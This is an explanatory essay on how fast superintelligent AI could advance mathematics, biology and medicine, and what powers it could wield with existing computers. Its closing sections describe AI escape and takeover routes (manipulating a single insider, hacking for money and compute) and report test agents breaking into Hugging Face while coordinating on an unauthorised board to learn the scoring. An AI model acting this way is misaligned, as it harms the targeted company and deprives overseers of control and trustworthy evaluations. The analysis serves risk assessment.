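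How much such a system could learn without new experiments depends on how many discoveries existing data contain. In biology, they have sometimes contained a great many. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and then predicted more than 200 million others. Forethought says that determining those structures by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of years of researchers' time. AlphaFold could do this because the known structures were a good guide to the unknown ones. Such data may not exist for a theory about something nobody has measured.

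### Ideas get harder to find

More research effort has not led to proportionally more discovery. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones (the economist behind the growth equation) and colleagues, examined a range of industries, products and firms and found that each researcher was achieving less over time. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

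As in AI research, falling returns matter less if the number of researchers keeps growing. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold over roughly four decades, doubling about every ten years. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort by AI doubles about every five months.

In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same kind of evidence. He agrees that AI could speed up problem-solving, but argues that "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part of science makes another part the bottleneck. He says science uses exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly.

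Suppose scientific progress has been linear because it depends on the logarithm of effort, which has grown exponentially. Each doubling of effort then produces the same amount of progress, and at 4% annual growth, effort doubles about every 18 years. If effort instead grew fivefold a year, as in the conservative scenario, it would double about 40 times as often, and science would advance about 40 times as fast. Linear progress in the past is therefore compatible with a future technology explosion, provided that only thinking has to grow. If laboratories, instruments and test subjects have to grow too, AI would help much less.

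Yudkowsky answers the bottleneck argument by saying that clever people find ways around bottlenecks. He argues that this is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He also admits that thinking faster has limited value by itself. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but their computers stayed the same, he guessed that progress might still be 50 times as fast, even with bottlenecks wasting 95% of the extra speed.

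Yudkowsky thinks that physics may be running short of accessible discoveries, but that technology remains far below what known physics allows. Chips, for example, still use far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's limit. Mathematics has no obvious end, and in 2026 it became the source of the best evidence of what AI could discover.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Under the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can always reverse the original. He found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public only a few weeks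 earlier, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Checking such a counterexample is mostly algebra. A computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, so no function can recover the input from the output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. This suggests that Claude was good at choosing where to look, as well as fast.

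The Riemann hypothesis was a much bigger problem. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important points where a function encoding the prime numbers equals zero lie on a single line. This would tightly limit how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. None of the roughly 650 ideas in its first session succeeded. In the second, about 60 AI agents worked on the problem together.

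Experts did not think this brought a proof any nearer. The number theorist James Maynard said "there is no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis itself, according to TechSpot. He may have been right about those approaches, but on 20 November, a little over three months after Anthropic's report, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude.

He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. They checked that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code ran and proved it, and that the proof did not exploit a bug in Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,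 also confirmed it with a second, independently written checker.

Human experts could not have checked it that quickly. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and nearly all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

The proof was a collaboration between Claude and an expert, Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months, and it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude seems to have done most of the final stage. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

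An unreleased OpenAI model needed far less guidance. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts the model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them. Few human mathematicians make progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime, but people chose the problems for the model, and choosing problems is an important part of research.

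OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Only about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People had to look for mistakes in the rest, and they read far more slowly than the model writes.

### Old ciphers

AI also did well at decipherment. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reported that people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September.

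A cipher is hard to break, but a solution is easy to check, because a wrong key usually produces nonsense instead of a readable letter. The AI can therefore discard thousands of bad guesses without asking anyone. These results are weaker evidence of superhuman thinking than the Riemann proof, since few skilled codebreakers had spent much time on most of the letters. But they do show how quickly a backlog can disappear once expert attention becomes plentiful.

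### Speed or quality?

The Riemann proof is the best evidence that AI can do more than fast human work, because leading mathematicians had attacked the problem for 167 years. Finding the proof may have required more writing than any person could do, since the original ran to 250,000 pages and was produced in a few months. But the proof itself did not need to be that long. Five days later, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too.

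Human understanding fell behind at once. Rubinstein and several AI models have written a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove, which it either takes from the Lean version or leaves for later. In April, before any of these results, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risked losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. AI can build on a verified theorem even if no one understands the proof, so having to explain results to people would not necessarily slow it down.

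Quick checking helped at every stage. Developers could train models on problems whose answers a computer can verify, the models could test their own attempts, and other people could trust the results within days. In 2026, AI did much worse on work that was harder to check, such as the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues gave it. In chemistry or medicine, finding out whether an idea is right usually takes an experiment that no computer can run overnight.

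## How much would experiments and trials hold it back?

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of a research project and laboratory work takes up the other 10%. If AI does the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the whole project goes about 9.9 times as fast. If thinking takes up only half of the project, it goes about twice as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

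where p is the share of the time that goes on thinking and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise the 9.9 only to 10. Going beyond that means shrinking the laboratory work, and halving it would raise the limit to 20.

Even if AI made the rest of the work instant, a ten-year project with one year of laboratory work would still take a year, which is longer than a hard takeoff. Biology and medicine are a good test of how much such delays matter, because researchers in these fields have to wait for cells, animals and patients.

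### Amodei's forecast

The best-known optimistic forecast for biology comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. By powerful AI he means a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

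Amodei suggests asking what the "returns to intelligence" are for each task, meaning how much being smarter helps and how soon. A laboratory that is waiting for mice to age, for example, gains little from another brilliant scientist. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human obstacles such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around some of them.

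His forecast depends on major discoveries, often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He guesses that large numbers of talented AIs working as researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as a part of bacterial immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

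Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. CRISPR was a neglected idea that worked, but nobody keeps a list of the neglected ideas that would have failed, and AI would have to test many of those too. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also have better equipment and funding than their rivals. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess.

He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because researchers need to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, and each round takes time. He therefore forecasts far slower progress than in a hard takeoff. If AI became superintelligent within three months, the first drugs it designed could still be in trials years later.

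### Which step would be slow?

Most of the capabilities Amodei forecasts need some physical step that faster thinking cannot remove. For each capability, the table lists the step likely to take longest.

| Power | Slow step |
|---|---|
| Preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases | testing, making and distributing the vaccines and drugs |
| Cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more | testing treatments for many cancers that vary and adapt |
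| Preventing Alzheimer's disease | waiting to see whether healthy people develop it |
| Curing most mental illness | measuring living brains and testing treatments on patients |
| Doubling the human lifespan | following treated people for decades |
| Brain emulation | recording a whole brain in enough detail |

Brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means capturing the pattern and activity of a person's brain and running it as software. Amodei thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than ten years, even with powerful AI. The software might be ready long before anyone could capture a brain's pattern and activity.

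Doubling the human lifespan is the hardest item to fit into Amodei's timetable. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he told an audience at Davos that if biologists would need 100 years to double it, AI might take 5 to 10. He is applying his general speed-up to a problem where experiments are unusually slow. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* points out that researchers can confirm that a treatment prevents ageing in the long run only by comparing the lifespans of treated and untreated people. A trial in 80-year-olds could show within a few years that a drug lowers their risk of death, but not that they will live to 150. AI might find a chemical sign of ageing that changes quickly, but researchers would still have to check that changing it lengthens lives.

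People might not need that proof to benefit. A drug that gave them ten more healthy years would leave them alive to receive the next one. Amodei thinks that if lifespans reached 150, most people now alive might survive until later treatments let them live as long as they want.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, separates inventing new AI methods from turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt them. It argues that faster invention would do little to speed up product development or adoption. After Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and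 reorganise their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed harder driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes can kill people, so companies could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in any research that needs experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy. Societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and the two think societies shouldn't.

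Medicine also shows why people want such tests. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learned poorly from each hour of driving, and future AI may learn much better. This answer works well for driving but less well for medicine. A drug trial measures what the drug does to patients, and a smarter observer cannot make a tumour respond or a side effect appear any sooner.

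The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. But selling a new drug, unlike asking a chatbot about a treatment plan, requires a regulator's permission. Amodei argues, more relevantly, that medicine is slow to develop new treatments but usually quick to use the ones that work.

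### Weak links

Economists call tasks that limit the output of a whole process "weak links". Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most models of an intelligence explosion, and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to the whole economy. Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of US output. In their model, suddenly having an infinite amount of software would make people only about 2% richer. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.

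*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits the model to US data. It finds that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines, whose productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster. Growth should therefore speed up as machines take over more tasks, but only gradually while people still do some essential ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can already do huge calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

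The model's forecasts are much lower than Amodei's. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the draft's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30%. Growth of 13% would double output in just under six years, which is too slow even for what Christiano calls a slow takeoff.

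The software example can mislead, because superintelligence would do much more than today's software does. By the same arithmetic, people would be twice as rich if AI could do tasks that make up half of the economy, and ten times as rich if it could do 90%. The argument is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon. Weak links are a strong reason to doubt that a brilliant AI confined to a data centre would transform medicine in months, but a much weaker reason to doubt it could do so over ten years, since by then AI might also run the laboratories.

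### Simulation in place of experiments

If AI could predict an experiment's result, nobody would have to run the experiment. Weather forecasting shows how much a good simulation can achieve. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that it predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the center's official forecasts five days ahead, but was only about as good at predicting their strength.

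An extra day of warning is a large gain after experts had spent decades improving forecasts, but the atmosphere's chaos makes each further day hard to add. In the simplest model of chaos, errors double at regular intervals. If they double every day, forecasters have to halve the initial error to predict one day further ahead, and cut it to about a thousandth to predict ten days further. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because small-scale errors, such as those in the position of a thunderstorm, grow faster than large ones.

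Narayanan and Kapoor believe that some other kinds of forecasting are already close to their limit. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, because too much of the outcome is random. The hurricane results are a reason for caution about such claims, since the old hurricane forecasts left more room for improvement than anyone could be sure of beforehand. But AI has far fewer past elections than storms to learn from.

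Living cells are also harder to simulate than storms. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to Amodei, describes how more than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but lack the data. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without testing it. Most measurements capture a cell at a single moment, so they miss the changes that a simulation has to reproduce.

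Cells also have backup systems that hide what each part does. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed normal. A model would need data on many such interactions. AI could help biologists choose what to measure, but they would have to do the measuring before simulation could bring large savings.

### More experiments at once, and better ones

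Suppose a project needs ten experiments that take a month each. If none depends on the results of another, ten laboratories can finish them all in a month. If each depends on the one before, the project takes ten months no matter how many laboratories work on it. Choosing experiments so well that only five are needed would cut that to five months. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries don't depend on one another, so he is open to a thousand years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years but doubts that a hundred years' worth could happen in one.

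Robots could shorten each round of experiments. McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week, with each step lasting from several hours to a day. Robots working at a person's speed could finish the manual steps in about a quarter of the time, because they could work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40.

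Lab robots could not make cells divide faster. Human cells divide roughly once a day, so multiplying them a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, takes about ten days. *E. coli* can do it in under three and a half hours, and *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, in about an hour and a half. Switching organisms can therefore save more time than buying robots, but bacteria are a poor substitute for human cells when testing a drug for people.

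Laboratory work is also full of unforeseen problems. The biologist Sam Rodriques's team spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques concluded that a robot could not replace people in such work unless it could notice something like an unexpected oily film on a dish.

Running many experiments at once is expensive, too. McCarty reports that the price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. A protein made of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA for a thousand such designs would cost about $300,000. AI could lower this cost by picking better designs.

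In biology, AI has made this kind of choice most successfully in protein design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that some of Claude's designs for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, beat those of human experts. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, says the next phase will need AI that sends its designs to an automated laboratory and learns from the results. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design* that checking results is slower and more expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics.

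### Drugs in trials

Testing a new drug takes much longer than testing a new protein. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the three phases of human trials.

| Phase | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: signs that it works | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
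| 3: comparison at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Of 100 drugs that start trials, only six or seven get through all three phases, which take roughly two to seven years in total. If better design doubled the phase 2 pass rate, 12 to 14 would get through, but each would take as long as before. The wait for a cure would shorten only where researchers now try one idea after another. If three drugs for a disease each failed after five years of testing and the fourth succeeded, starting with the fourth would save 15 years.

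More effective drugs could also make trials quicker. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. If a drug's effect is three times as large, a trial generally needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But even a small trial of a very good drug has to last long enough for delayed side effects to appear.

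By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. One such drug had dropped out in phase 1 and another had failed an early phase 2 trial. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In June, Taylor (2026) reported in *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* that it had beaten a rival drug in a direct comparison. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA has begun its review and should decide in mid-March 2027. That is nine months after Taylor's report, and an entire hard takeoff could happen in that time.

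Zasocitinib is also weak evidence of what AI can do for medicine. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug. AI-assisted drugs that finish trials in 2026 were also designed with models from several years earlier, so they show how long testing takes but are little evidence of how well the latest models design drugs. The first fair test of the latest models' designs will come around the end of the decade, unless trials get faster.

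### An enzyme system found in a day

A discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 shows the gap between thinking and testing within one project. Its scientists asked Claude to search a DNA database for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have already given biologists useful tools. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software finds only the kinds of features it was programmed to find. Human experts can spot other oddities, but they have far too much data to read.

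*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins that ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether they matched any known system or published paper.

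The pattern resembles CRISPR, in which a row of DNA repeats holds a set of RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its targets. Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the virus turns its own repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it uses those RNAs. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology, according to a Chinese report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*.

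Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown after an update on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement. Anthropic hopes that searches like this will reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. If the analysis would have taken two months and working out the function takes another year, cutting the analysis to one day would shorten the project from 14 months to about 12.

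Whether Claude made the discovery first and on its own is in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. If the Copenhagen team made the discovery first, the case is weaker evidence that AI can find what people miss, but still evidence that AI can work quickly.

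### Why defences may lag behind threats

Slow experiments may delay protective technologies more than harmful ones. Jones warns that weak links could hold back the benefits of AI while bringing its risks sooner, because damage to a single link can disable a whole chain. Vaccine makers have to test a vaccine, show that it is safe for healthy people, produce it for millions and deliver it. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak doesn't have to prove that anything is safe, and needs to find only one gap in a country's defences.

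Anthropic has acknowledged that the ability to design biological molecules could help a bad actor as well as a doctor. When it published its protein results, it was still blocking protein design and other sensitive biology tasks on Claude Fable 5, and it planned to give vetted scientists access. Such limits delay misuse only while every developer of equally capable AI applies them.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controlling who has AI is a brittle defence because it depends on a single chokepoint. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience instead, spreading defences across society. In biology, that could include better outbreak monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. These take years to build, so they would help in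 a hard takeoff only if governments had started well beforehand.

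## What could it do with existing computers alone?

In a takeoff lasting days, AI would become superintelligent before anyone could build a factory, run a drug trial or even take delivery of new chips. Shipping goods across the world by sea takes weeks, but a message gets there in a fraction of a second, so the AI's first powers would be those it could use through existing computers and networks.

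### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of Grace's reading guide, summarises them and their uses. The last column of this table adds what each would need besides existing computers.

| Superpower | Possible use | What else it needs |
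|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | becoming more intelligent | nothing at first |
| Strategy | reaching distant goals despite opposition | some way to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | winning support, escaping human control | people who will listen |
| Hacking | stealing money and computing power, escaping human control | targets connected to a network |
| Technology research | weapons, surveillance, space transport | laboratories and factories, for most inventions |
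| Economic productivity | earning money | customers, and machines for physical work |

The first four need only software and a network connection. Technology research and economic productivity need only software for part of what they cover.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any human would not qualify if the world's security teams, working together and using their own AI, could still stop it. But an AI with one superpower might use it to gain others. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a brilliant manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a brilliant hacker could steal the money to hire them.

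The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both point out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared, such as from a mouse's brain to an elephant's, had no such effect. How much power intelligence brings may therefore differ from one ability to the next.

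### Self-improvement and strategy

Self-improvement would drive the takeoff itself and strengthen the other five abilities.

Strategy is the hardest of the six to measure. A plan to win a war or take over a market is carried out only once, often over years, and luck affects the result. Developers therefore can't train AI in strategy the way they train it in mathematics. A superintelligence might still be a far better strategist than any general or chief executive, but there is little evidence either way. It would also need another ability, such as persuasion or hacking, to carry out its plans.

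### Social manipulation

Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large randomised experiments. Typically, people rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with people who had no such conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

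Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The US presidential experiment had 2,306 participants. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

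AI has also beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21.

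AI changed people's opinions more than human debaters did, largely because it wrote so much. Its average reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence of speed superintelligence rather than quality superintelligence.

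AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Much of this increase came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures.

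Outside experiments like these, AI has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 US voters recruited to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. In a vote on the policy, this would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

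Four in ten users in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about economics. Those who did hardly changed their minds. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Superhuman manipulation or a modest ceiling?

AI is already better than the best human persuaders at this kind of conversation, but the effects are modest and fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

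Larger models are not much more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

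Other evidence suggests that AI has not reached a ceiling in persuasion. Post-training made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another of about the same size, which is more than a 100-fold increase in compute would add. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, a conversation with AI raised support for a policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

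All these experiments measure average shifts in opinion, but an AI trying to escape human control might need to persuade only one person with the right access. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of giving in, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. But any of the others could report the attempt. The experiments also leave out bribery, blackmail and impersonation. They are good evidence that AI could not quickly talk a whole country into something, but weak evidence about whether it could find one accomplice.

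### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

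GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, though always the same network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, so $1 million would pay for 20,000 such runs. But a setup error had given the model a head start, no security team was watching the network, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version.

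AI's hacking ability has repeatedly grown faster than the institute estimated. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models substantially exceeded even that pace. These figures may still be too low, since the institute has warned that tests with small computing budgets can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

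In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR (2026), which sent investigators to OpenAI, reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mostly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

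The break-in is stronger evidence than a simulation because the agents faced a real company's defences. It is also some evidence of strategic ability, since the agents coordinated without anyone telling them to. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But breaking into one company takes far less capability than defeating the rest of the world's defences combined.

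Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages. They can search their own programs for flaws before an attacker sees them, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. If AI eventually found nearly all the flaws in widely used software, hacking could become harder than it is today.

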